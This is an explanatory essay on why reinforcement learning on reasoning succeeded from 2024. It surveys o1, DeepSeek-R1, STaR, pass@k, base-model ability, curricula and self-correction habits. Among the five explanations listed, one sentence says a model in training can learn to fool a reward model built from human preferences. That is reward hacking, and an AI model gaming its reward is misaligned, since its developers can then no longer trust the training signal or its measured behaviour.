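# Why reinforcement learning on reasoning succeeded only from 2024

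## What happened in 2024 and how to test an explanation of it

Reinforcement learning on reasoning is a way of training language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model attempts problems, a program marks the answers, and the training makes successful attempts more likely to recur. Researchers had tried versions of this since about 2021, with modest or narrow gains. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained by large-scale reinforcement learning. It solved about 74% of the problems on a demanding high-school mathematics exam, where the company's earlier model GPT-4o had solved about 9%. Two Chinese companies published similar scores four months later, and the rest of the industry soon took up the method. Several things had changed since the earlier attempts, and accounts differ on which of them led to the better results.

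### How the training works

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but only continues the text it is given. The *RLHF Book*, Nathan Lambert's textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example from Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with fragments of unrelated web text. Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining, including fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning.

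If a school buys 7 boxes of 12 pencils and hands out 15, a model asked how many are left can write "69" immediately, or it can write the steps first, 7 × 12 = 84 and then 84 − 15 = 69. These written steps are called a chain of thought. They help because the model predicts each new token from all the text so far, including its own, so once it has written "84" it only has the subtraction left to do. On a competition problem, the chain can be thousands of tokens long.

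Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, builds on this with a loop:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, with some randomness so that they differ. Each complete answer is a rollout.
2. A program extracts the final number from each rollout and compares it with 69. A match earns a reward of 1, anything else 0.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that the text of the rewarded rollouts becomes more probable and the text of the others less so.
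4. The updated model starts again on further problems, for hundreds or thousands of rounds.

Nobody shows the model how to solve the problem, and the program doesn't check the steps, so a rollout that reaches 69 through two errors that cancel out earns the full reward. For programming tasks, the checker runs the model's code against a set of tests, and the rest of the loop stays the same.

The third step needs some way to decide how strongly to push. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, sampled 16 rollouts per question and scored each one against the rest of its group:

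$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and its advantage $A_i$ determines whether training makes that rollout more or less likely, and how strongly. Suppose 4 of the 16 rollouts reach 69. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem gives no training signal. A model that never solves a problem therefore cannot learn from it this way.

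Two measures of success recur in this literature. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves in at least one of k attempts. Lambert, in *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook, gives the usual estimate for a problem on which $c$ of $n$ sampled answers are correct:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

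The ratio is the chance that k answers drawn from the n are all wrong. With 4 correct pencil answers out of 16, pass@1 is 25% and pass@8 is 96%. So a model can have a low pass@1 on a problem that it would very likely solve given several attempts. When training raises pass@1, the model may have learned something new, or it may now do reliably what it used to do occasionally. The second possibility is called elicitation, and much of the argument about 2024 depends on whether that is what happened.

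### From STaR to R1

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early version of the loop. GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, wrote out reasoning for many questions. The researchers kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the model on it, and repeated the process. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take two to eight steps, the model reached 10.7%, against 5.8% for the same model trained to give answers directly. It did far better on multiple-choice questions about common sense, where it nearly matched a model thirty times its size. Lambert writes in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* that researchers working between STaR and o1 either did not scale their methods as far as DeepSeek later did, or improved the model at mathematics and code but made it worse in general.

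o1 had neither limitation. The exam in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, or AIME, a 15-question paper with whole-number answers that serves as a qualifier for the US olympiad. On the 2024 papers GPT-4o had a pass@1 of 9.3% and o1 had 74.4%. The gains extended to other fields: from 50.6% to 77.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from a rating of 808 to one of 1,673 on the competitive programming site Codeforces. They did not extend to everything, since human raters did not prefer the preview version of o1 on some ordinary writing tasks. OpenAI reported that accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking. It described neither the base model nor the algorithm, so o1 established that the thing could be done and left outsiders to guess how.

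Two reports in January 2025 supplied much of the missing detail. *DeepSeek-R1* is the more useful one for explaining the timing because it describes a model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. Fixed rules rewarded the model for a correct answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. Over thousands of training steps, pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0% in the January version of the paper, and to 77.9% in the revised version. On a 15-question paper, that is a rise from 2 or 3 correct answers to nearly 12. With so few questions, a gap of several points between two models means little, but a rise of 62 points is meaningful.

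R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek fixed this in the final model, R1, with several further stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8%, only about two points above R1-Zero, so nearly all the improvement on this exam came from the plain loop.

The other report, *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025), came from the Chinese lab Moonshot. It reported 77.5% on AIME 2024 and remarked that earlier published work on reinforcement learning for language models had not produced competitive results. By May 2025 many other groups were doing similar work. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng et al., 2025) surveyed replications that reached comparable performance with open data, although DeepSeek had released neither its training data nor its full settings. A secret trick at a single company is therefore an unlikely explanation. However, the replications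 are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because many consisted of fine-tuning models on reasoning that R1 had written.

STaR and R1-Zero run on nearly the same principle. Zelikman and colleagues noted in 2022 that STaR approximates a standard reinforcement learning objective in which wrong answers contribute nothing. But with STaR, a small model solved about a tenth of a set of school word problems, while with R1-Zero, a large model solved more than three-quarters of an olympiad qualifier. Whether or not this jump broke with the trend of earlier models, something must have changed between the two.

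### Five explanations and a combined answer

Five candidates dominate the discussion.

1. Base models had improved to the point where they solved hard problems at least occasionally, which gave the loop correct answers to reinforce.
2. Models could now write much longer answers, with room to check a step, notice an error and try another route.
3. Developers spent far more computing power on reinforcement learning than anyone had before.
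4. Developers turned to mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, and away from rewards that came from a learned model of human preferences, which a language model under training can learn to fool.
5. Developers dropped complicated machinery, such as a critic (a second network that estimates how well a half-finished answer will turn out), for simpler algorithms that are cheaper and easier to run at scale.

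The January reports credit quite different causes. DeepSeek's revised paper concludes that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that unlocking it takes hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power. These are the first, third and fourth explanations. *Kimi k1.5* emphasizes the second and fifth, which are long context (the ability to handle a lot of text at once) and a simple framework without tree search, critics or the scoring of individual steps. The two lists barely overlap, even though the teams reported nearly the same score in the same month. Both teams had all five ingredients, so their success is weak evidence about which one had been missing before.

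In the *RLHF Book*, under the heading "Why Does RL Work Now?", Lambert gives several causes. The first is stability. Reinforcement learning had a reputation for failing to learn at all or crashing partway, and developers have learned to manage both problems. The second is open-source software that makes the method easy to try. Lambert adds that reinforcement learning for reasoning seems to have become viable only with leading models from about 2024 onwards, which suggests that the base model needs a minimum level of ability. Elsewhere in the chapter, Lambert calls models with long context a prerequisite. In the lecture version, Lambert replaces software in the main list with the clean reward signal that mathematics and code provide, contrasting it with the rewards used in training on human preferences.

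This is a sound inventory of what a working setup contains, but it is less helpful on timing because it leaves out how much each cause mattered. Open-source libraries probably explain why so many groups could follow DeepSeek in 2025, but they don't explain o1 well, because a large company built it in-house. The argument that models first needed a minimum level of ability, as stated, rests largely on dates, and the same dates fit anything else that arrived in 2024.

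### Necessary, sufficient and binding

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing three questions. An ingredient is necessary if training fails without it, whatever else is in place, and sufficient if having it is enough for success. To explain why success came only from 2024, an ingredient must have been the binding constraint in 2023, meaning that its absence still prevented success when the other ingredients were already there.

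STaR shows that a condition can be necessary without being sufficient. It found that GPT-2, an older and weaker model, could not start learning from its own correct answers, even on simple arithmetic, because it produced almost none. The base model therefore needs some ability. GPT-J had enough to start this process in 2022 but still ended at 10.7% on school word problems, so that minimum was not sufficient. Neither result settles whether researchers in 2023 lacked a base model with more ability. Checkable answers may well be necessary too, but STaR already used them in 2022, so they cannot by themselves explain the success in 2024.

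There may also have been more than one binding constraint. Some ingredients partly replace each other. For example, a base model that succeeds more often needs fewer rollouts per correct answer, and so less computing power. Others may be useless alone, such as room for a long answer, which doesn't help a model that fills it with repetition.

### Three tests

The first test is whether the ingredient was missing before 2024. Checking dates is a good way to rule candidates out, but "missing" can mean either that an ingredient did not exist or that nobody was using it at scale. Lambert describes the change as more a reallocation of effort between stages of training than a new kind of reinforcement learning. If that is right, the delay was partly due to what laboratories chose to try. The public record is also incomplete, since OpenAI may have had any of the five ingredients well before it announced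 o1.

The second test is whether training fails today without the ingredient. The standard method is to remove it from a setup that works and train again. A clear failure suggests that the ingredient is necessary, and success is evidence against that, though other parts of a modern setup may be strong enough to make up for a loss that would have made training fail in 2023.

The third test is whether adding the ingredient to an older setup makes that setup work. One can apply a 2025 training recipe to a 2023 model, or a 2022 algorithm to a recent base model, and see which combination works. This test comes closest to identifying the binding constraint, because it recreates the earlier situation with one thing changed. If the old setup now works, the added ingredient was very likely what it lacked. A failure is harder to interpret, because the ingredient may be irrelevant, or it may be one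 of two missing ingredients that are both needed.

An ingredient that passes all three tests is a strong candidate to explain the timing. One that fails the first but passes the second is a precondition that researchers had already met. One that passes the first but fails the second arrived at the right time and may have made training cheaper or more convenient, but the breakthrough could probably have happened without it.

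## Base models that answer correctly often enough to learn

The simplest explanation of the timing is that base models became good enough to learn from their own attempts. It rests on three claims:

1. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model already produces.
2. Before about 2024, models almost never produced a correct answer to a hard problem.
3. Training on hard problems therefore had nothing to strengthen until better pretraining raised the success rate.

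Under DeepSeek's scoring rule, if all 16 rollouts for a problem are wrong, each gets an advantage of zero, so there is nothing to strengthen. An algorithm could in principle learn by making wrong answers less likely, but a hard problem has far more wrong answers than right ones, so suppressing a few barely narrows the search. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that penalizing wrong answers alone can make a model worse. To learn from hard problems, the model therefore has to answer some of them correctly now and then.

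### How often a group contains something to learn from

Suppose a model has probability $p$ of solving a problem on any one attempt. A group of 16 rollouts is all wrong with probability $(1-p)^{16}$ and all right with probability $p^{16}$. Otherwise it is a mixed group, the only kind that gives a signal:

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1-(1-p)^{16}-p^{16}$$

On a hard problem $p^{16}$ is practically zero, so the formula reduces to the chance of at least one correct answer. DeepSeek used 32 questions in each training step of R1-Zero, so if all the questions were equally hard, the average number of useful questions per step would be 32 times that chance.

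| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a mixed group | Useful questions out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 15% | 4.8 |
| 15.6% | 93% | 30 |
| 77.9% | 98% | 31 |

The last two rows use R1-Zero's AIME scores before and after training. DeepSeek trained on other questions, so these rows are only a rough guide to its training run. At a success rate of 0.1%, about 60% of training steps would have no correct answer among their 512 rollouts, while at 15.6% nearly every question would contribute.

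The scoring rule partly makes up for the scarcity of correct answers by giving rare successes more weight. A lone correct rollout among 16 gets an advantage of +3.87, compared with +1.73 for each correct rollout when there are four. This can backfire when the success rate is very low. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right about once in a thousand attempts. A model with a success rate of 0.1% may be getting its few rewards by guessing, and training then strengthens whatever bad reasoning came before the guess.

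The table also assumes that the model has the same chance of solving every problem, but real models do better on some problems than on others. If a model with an average of 15.6% solves every problem 15.6% of the time, 93% of its groups are mixed. If it instead solves a fifth of the problems 78% of the time and the rest never, only about 20% of its groups are mixed. For a given average, equal chances produce the most mixed groups, so the figures in the table are upper limits.

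The finished R1's accuracy varied widely from problem to problem. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a pass@1 of 79.8% on AIME 2024 but a pass@64 of only 90.0%, meaning that 64 attempts produced no correct answer on a tenth of the problems. A model with a 79.8% chance on each problem would have solved practically all of them in 64 attempts.

Uneven accuracy across problems can also help a weak model learn. A model that averages 0.1% on a hard exam may still solve a few of the problems one time in ten, and a developer who finds those problems and trains only on them has a good signal. Whether training can start therefore depends less on average accuracy than on whether the developer can find enough problems that the model solves sometimes but not always.

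### From reliable steps to correct answers

Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and any error ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time reaches the correct answer 36% of the time, since $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. Changes in per-step accuracy affect training more for weaker models.

| Reliability of each step | Success on the whole problem | Chance of a mixed group of 16 |
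|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 17% |
| 90% | 12% | 87% |
| 95% | 36% | over 99% |
| 99% | 82% | 96% |

As accuracy per step rises from 70% to 90%, the training signal goes from almost none to almost full. Steady progress in pretraining could therefore have made a failing method work within one or two generations of models, with no change to the method. The main strength of this explanation is that it accounts for both the suddenness of the success and its date.

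This simplified calculation treats errors as independent and assumes that the model never recovers from one. A model that notices a mistake and goes back to fix it will do better than the table's figures, and some base models already do this to a degree. Problems also vary in length, so a model that fails on 20-step problems may do well on five-step ones.

### The case that the base model was the hard part

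Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI applied the argument to DeepSeek in the group's newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, after R1's release in January 2025. Erdil wrote that reinforcement learning works much better on a base model that already performs well, because the model earns rewards more often early in training. He called having a base model as good, cheap and fast as DeepSeek-V3 "most of the difficulty". Cost and speed matter because each training step needs hundreds of long answers. A cheaper model can make more attempts for the same money, which partly compensates for a low success rate.

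Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much computing power to train as DeepSeek-V3 but did significantly worse on benchmarks. Erdil attributes the difference to V3's better architecture and perhaps better data. His comparison suggests that a developer in late 2024 could start from a much stronger base model than a year earlier without a larger budget.

DeepSeek's own account emphasizes V3's pretraining data, which included a lot of mathematics and code. The data also included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says it did not add on purpose. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, training on this data lets the base model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning can then pick out and strengthen the good ones. Model-written answers have multiplied on the web since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, which is one reason to expect later base models to start from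 a higher success rate.

Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave the broadest version of this argument in an essay, *The Second Half* (2025). Yao divides reinforcement learning into the algorithm, the environment in which the system acts, and the system's priors, meaning what it knows before training starts. For a long time researchers worked mostly on algorithms and started nearly every experiment from scratch. OpenAI then built many environments, and its agents mastered some of them, including the video game Dota, but what they learned in one domain did not transfer to another. Yao argues that these agents lacked the priors that pretraining on language supplies. Once a system has those priors and can reason before it acts, Yao writes, the algorithm "might be the most trivial part".

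Yao's early work shows that a pretrained model was not enough. In 2019 Yao used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2 to play text-based games. The agent needed millions of steps to improve at a single game and could not transfer its skill to new ones. To fix this, Yao let the model think in words before choosing a move, so it could use general knowledge from pretraining.

The essay explains well why language models generalized where earlier reinforcement learning agents did not. It accounts less well for the timing, because it says the missing piece became apparent with GPT-2 or GPT-3, and GPT-3 appeared in 2020. If priors explain the success of 2024, they must have improved in the four years after GPT-3, and the essay does not measure any such improvement.

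### DeepSeek's failures with small models

A supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* provides the most direct evidence from a development effort. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on two smaller models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 16 billion in a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models tended to repeat themselves, and the extra reasoning did not make them more accurate. DeepSeek then moved to models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters, which improved substantially. It concluded that reinforcement learning from a base model depends heavily on the model's capacity.

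This only partly fits the argument. The small models' answers grew longer, but they should have stayed much the same if the models had never earned a reward. Rewards for correct formatting might explain some of the change. The failure DeepSeek describes looks more like an inability to use the extra length than a lack of correct answers. The larger models also came from different developers and generations, so size was not the only difference.

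Another experiment in the same paper shows that 7 billion parameters can be enough for reinforcement learning to work, and competence in the subject seems to matter more than model size. DeepSeek used Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model released in August 2024, one month before o1, to be sure that the pretraining text contained no reasoning written by the new kind of model. After about 10,000 training steps, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek did not report the base model's score before reinforcement learning, so the exact gain is uncertain, but the training clearly helped.

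A comparison of two 32-billion-parameter models supports this. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B-Base by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science problems, and the model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into a Qwen model of the same size, by fine-tuning that model on about 800,000 samples generated with R1, and it scored 72.6%.

So a model of that size can learn reasoning that solves nearly three-quarters of the exam, but it did not find that reasoning through its own trial and error. Even a distilled model with 7 billion parameters reached 55.5%. Small models can evidently use long reasoning once they have seen a stronger model do it, but they cannot discover it from their own attempts. This is what one would expect if the base model's range of answers limits what reinforcement learning can find.

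The comparison is somewhat unfair to reinforcement learning, because a distilled model learns from every token of a long worked solution, while a model trained by reinforcement learning gets a single reward for a whole answer. A much longer reinforcement learning run might close part of the gap, though DeepSeek doubted that small models would catch up this way even with enormous computing power.

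### Whether easier problems could have helped weaker models

The argument is about hard problems, but developers can start with easier ones. In 2022, GPT-J solved 10.7% of school word problems after STaR's training. By the formula above, up to 84% of groups of 16 answers to such problems could have contained both correct and incorrect answers. Researchers could have started with these problems and moved on to harder ones, or sampled far more answers to each hard problem.

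Larger groups of attempts help, but the number needed rises quickly as the success rate falls. A model with a success rate of 15.6% has a 93% chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. For the same chance, a model at 1% needs about 270 attempts, and a model at 0.1% needs about 2,700, roughly 170 times as many as the first model. More computing power can therefore make up for some weakness in the base model. However, at 0.1% on AIME the extra attempts would also produce many lucky guesses, and a model that never succeeds gains nothing from larger groups.

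Using easier problems is the more promising approach. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested it on a puzzle whose difficulty they could set exactly. The model is given a list of connections between numbered points, which form a star with several branches, and must find the path from the center to a given tip. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never solved the version with ten branches of ten points each. Its success rate stayed at zero after training with each of four methods, including three designed for scarce rewards. One of these three scores each step by whether continuing from it leads to more correct answers, so when every continuation fails, all the steps get the same score. All four methods worked on a version with three branches of three points, which the model solved about 20% of the time before training.

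Prakash and Buvanesh then kept the simplest of the four algorithms unchanged and added an equal number of easier puzzles, with five branches of five points, to the training data. The model learned to solve the hard version too. Two other mixtures did not help with the hard puzzle. When the easier puzzles had two branches of five points, the model learned to try two branches and stop, which is not enough when there are ten. When they had five branches of two points, it learned to look up the answer directly in the list and showed no sign of backtracking. Mixing all the difficulties did help, so a developer doesn't need to know in advance which level is right.

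The experiment refutes the simple form of the argument, that a model with no success on a hard task has nothing to learn from. However, it tested only one artificial puzzle, and the model still needed some success on the easier versions. A five-branch puzzle is also very similar to a ten-branch one. School word problems may not prepare a model for olympiad mathematics nearly as well.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, looked more closely at what the base model has to know. They pretrained small models of 100 million parameters on artificial word problems and controlled everything in the data. They measured a problem's difficulty by its number of arithmetic operations, and pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10. An answer counted as correct only if every intermediate step and the final number were right.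 In 128 attempts, the base model could sometimes solve problems with 11 to 14 operations, but it almost never solved those with 15 to 20.

The researchers then applied reinforcement learning on problems of varying difficulty. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which they call the model's edge of competence, raised pass@128 by up to 42%, both on those problems and on harder ones that the model had almost never solved. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too hard for the model. On problems that pretraining had already covered, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but left pass@128 unchanged, so it only made the model more reliable there.

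This result qualifies the claim that reinforcement learning only strengthens what a model already produces. The claim holds at each training step, but the model changes between steps. Learning to solve 12-operation problems can enable the model to solve some 15-operation problems, and training can then strengthen answers that the original base model would almost never have written.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how much of the pretraining data consisted of problems in an unfamiliar setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. These problems were all very easy, with only two operations. Reinforcement learning could carry the model's skills over to the new setting, even for problems with 20 operations, when these examples made up 1% of the data, but not when they made up 0.1% or none. The base model needed the basic pieces from which to build solutions, but it did not need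 to have seen hard problems in that setting. The 1% threshold comes from an artificial setup and is weak evidence of how much data a large model would need.

The same researchers found that some of this preparation can happen during mid-training, a stage between ordinary pretraining and post-training that uses selected data. With the same total computing power, mid-training on problems at the edge of the model's competence followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Some of what looks like a general improvement in base models may therefore come from mid-training on such problems.

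Reinforcement learning can also succeed from low initial accuracy on tasks other than arithmetic. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, on five kinds of puzzle. They compared ordinary reinforcement learning with a version that showed the model two worked examples before some of the training problems. The share of problems with examples fell from half at the start of training to none by the end, and the model took the final test without examples.

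| Task | Before training | Ordinary training | With worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words alphabetically | 1.3% | 53.3% | 75.7% |
| Spelling a word backwards | 4.3% | 51.0% | 52.7% |
| Making 24 from four numbers | 4.3% | 48.0% | 60.7% |
| Finding the rule in rows of numbers | 4.7% | 26.0% | 30.7% |
| Transforming a grid of numbers | 1.3% | 6.0% | 8.0% |

Word sorting and grid transformation both started at a 1.3% success rate, but ordinary training raised word sorting to 53% and grid transformation to only 6%. The starting success rate is therefore a poor predictor of the result. Part of the reason may be that sorting problems vary in difficulty. A list of three words is much easier to sort than a list of ten, so the model can start learning from short lists. The grid task may also need skills that the model lacked entirely.

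Partial credit can also help a model learn when it never fully succeeds at first. Agashe and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs in Q, a specialized language for financial databases. The model began with no complete successes, but the reward counted how many tests a program passed, so partly correct programs earned some credit. The model reached 5.0% with ordinary training and 26.3% with worked examples. This method is harder to apply to a mathematics problem with a single final answer.

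Practitioners have met the same barrier and removed it in similar ways. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run on a task far beyond the base model's reach, in which the signal was zero throughout. The same setup began to learn when it started with an easier task and moved up. The resulting advice is to stop a run if the first few steps produce no reward and no mixed groups, instead of waiting 156 steps to confirm the failure. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) rewrites hard problems as simpler variants and raises the difficulty as the model improves. It also describes starting the model from part of a stronger model's solution, which requires having a stronger model.

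These results weaken this explanation for why the method had not succeeded by 2023. Mixing easier problems into the training data needs no new algorithm, and Agashe and colleagues used only 20 worked examples per puzzle, few enough for people to write by hand. A low success rate on olympiad problems was therefore probably not enough by itself to hold the method back. But easier problems do not guarantee progress. *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (2026) notes that methods like STaR learn from the easier problems but still struggle when a task is too far beyond what the model can currently explore. A weak model needs a series of problems without large gaps in difficulty, and it needs the basic skills that the harder problems combine.

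GPT-J may well have lacked those skills, since it had plenty of correct answers to learn from on school problems and its accuracy still levelled off at about a tenth. The recent experiments cannot confirm this, because their Qwen and Llama models date from late 2024, when even small models had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and their 100-million-parameter models had a pretraining designed for the task. The experiments show that easier problems can help a recent model learn a task it cannot yet do. Whether the same approach would have worked on a model from 2022 or 2023 depends on how much of the necessary knowledge that model already had.

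## Checking and backtracking already present in base models

Starting accuracy is a poor guide to the gain from training, so a more specific version of the base-model explanation holds that reinforcement learning needs a model that already sometimes checks a result, abandons a failing approach or splits a problem into parts. Newer base models had learned these habits from their pretraining text, and training made the habits more frequent because answers that used them were right more often. Older models mostly followed one approach to the end without checking it, so training had no such habits to strengthen and longer answers helped little.

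### Two models with the same starting score

The best-known evidence comes from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers using the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game requires little mathematical knowledge but a lot of trial and error. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used it to train two base models of about 3 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. The models started from similar low scores and went through the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning. After about 30 steps, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60%, compared with about 30% for Llama.

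The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, count four habits in the answers:

- verification, or checking an intermediate result
- backtracking, or dropping an approach after an error
- subgoal setting, or breaking the problem into smaller steps
- backward chaining, or working back from the target to the given numbers

Qwen showed more of all four habits than Llama before any reinforcement learning, and its improvement during training coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking. Llama showed little of either throughout. Llama-3.1-70B, more than twenty times as large as the small Llama, had more of these habits but still rarely backtracked.

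Comparing Qwen and Llama cannot establish the cause, because the two models differ in many other ways. Gandhi and colleagues therefore taught Llama the habits before repeating the reinforcement learning. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write solutions to Countdown problems using only specified habits, then fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 of these solutions, a step they call priming. When the examples included backtracking, Llama improved at least as much as Qwen had. When they contained all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification, while the other two faded. Which habits survive probably depends on the task, since Countdown rewards trying many combinations and discarding the bad ones.

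Two control groups tested whether Llama had only needed room to write more. One learned from examples with an empty chain of thought, and the other learned from examples filled with meaningless placeholders to match the length of the real ones. Both ended at about 30–35%, close to the original Llama's score.

Most surprisingly, Llama primed only with solutions that had failed to reach the target did as well after reinforcement learning as the version primed with correct solutions. The model evidently learned a way of searching from the examples, then learned from the rewards which searches succeed. This fits with the results from DeepSeek's small models, whose answers grew longer without becoming more accurate, perhaps because the models had no useful habits to apply in the extra length.

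However, a Countdown attempt with a wrong answer can still contain correct arithmetic and sensible choices about what to try next, and a much stronger model wrote the examples. The experiment also covers only one game, two small models and answers of at most 1,024 tokens. Qwen is an awkward test case because some Qwen models improve even when the rewards are random.

Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of unknown pretraining data in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* by training very small models from scratch, with 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku. One version learned from the full record of a systematic search, including dead ends, while the other learned only from correct solutions. Reinforcement learning then improved the first version whether it could write short answers or long ones. The second version got better at single attempts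 but worse when it could make many.

Before reinforcement learning, backtracking beat sampling many direct solutions on Sudoku but lost to it on Countdown when both methods had equal computing power. So a habit such as backtracking can be a good starting point for training even if it is not yet the best way to solve the problem. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similar split in the literature. When a finished model reflects on its answer, it mostly confirms what it already had, but including reflection in the training data makes first attempts more accurate.

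### Self-correction before reinforcement learning

*DeepSeek-R1* attributes self-verification and reflection to reinforcement learning, concluding that they appeared to emerge on their own during training. Other researchers adopted the phrase "aha moment" for the point when R1-Zero seemed to learn to stop and reconsider.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, checked whether the behavior was new by running DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was made from, on 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. The base model already produced a fair number of self-corrections. In one answer about Pascal's triangle it wrote, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Nearly all the other base models they tested did something similar.

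Training made R1-Zero correct itself more often than its base model did, but its answers with self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate than those without. Counting self-reflection phrases is therefore a weak measure of how well a model reasons. Reflection may still be useful, since hard problems may prompt more of it and also produce more wrong answers.

The same study shows how easily a prompt can lead researchers to underestimate a base model. Researchers usually put the question in a template that marks it as something to answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics tests when given only the question, but 0.0% with the template DeepSeek had used. Reports that older base models could not reason or correct themselves may therefore reflect the prompts as much as the models.

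*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from the company Essential AI, looked for the origin of self-correction earlier still, within pretraining. The company's researchers tested 40 versions of the open OLMo-2 models (7, 13 and 32 billion parameters), saved at different points in pretraining. They gave each version a chain of thought with a deliberate error that led to a wrong answer, added the word "Wait," and let the model continue. They used six sets of tasks, including arithmetic, code and general knowledge, for a total of 240 combinations of model version and task set. The model recovered from the error at least once in 231 of these combinations. When the errors were the model's own, it did so in 154.

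One recovery in a whole task set is a lenient standard, so the trend with pretraining compute is more informative. On errors planted by the researchers, accuracy rose with the logarithm of compute (average correlation 0.76). On school word problems, later versions of the models pointed out their own mistakes much more often (correlation 0.75) but corrected them only slightly more often (0.26). Models seem to learn to recognize errors before they learn to fix them. The researchers suggest that a base model may need to pass some threshold of self-reflection before post-training can turn it into a reasoning model, but they did not test this.

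### Whether training adds anything new

If the habits are already in the base model, training might only bring them out. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the strongest version of this claim in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, giving both many attempts at each problem. The trained models solved more problems when the number of attempts was small, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as it grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

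For example, suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training raises the first rate to 95% but lowers the second to zero.

| | First problem | Second problem | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

Reinforcement learning can make a model much more likely to answer correctly on the first try, yet leave it unable to solve a problem that the base model could solve. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern in a training run where pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved.

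They also measured how surprising the trained model's answers were to the base model, using perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T\right)^{-1/T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_T$ are the probabilities that the base model gives to each token after reading the problem and the answer up to that point. A perplexity of 2 means that it gave the tokens an average probability of one half (using the geometric mean). The trained model's answers had low perplexity, in the same range as the answers that the base model was most likely to write itself. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model could already produce this reasoning. However, this part of the study used only two problems. An average over thousands of tokens can also hide a few hundred where the base model would usually have written something else.

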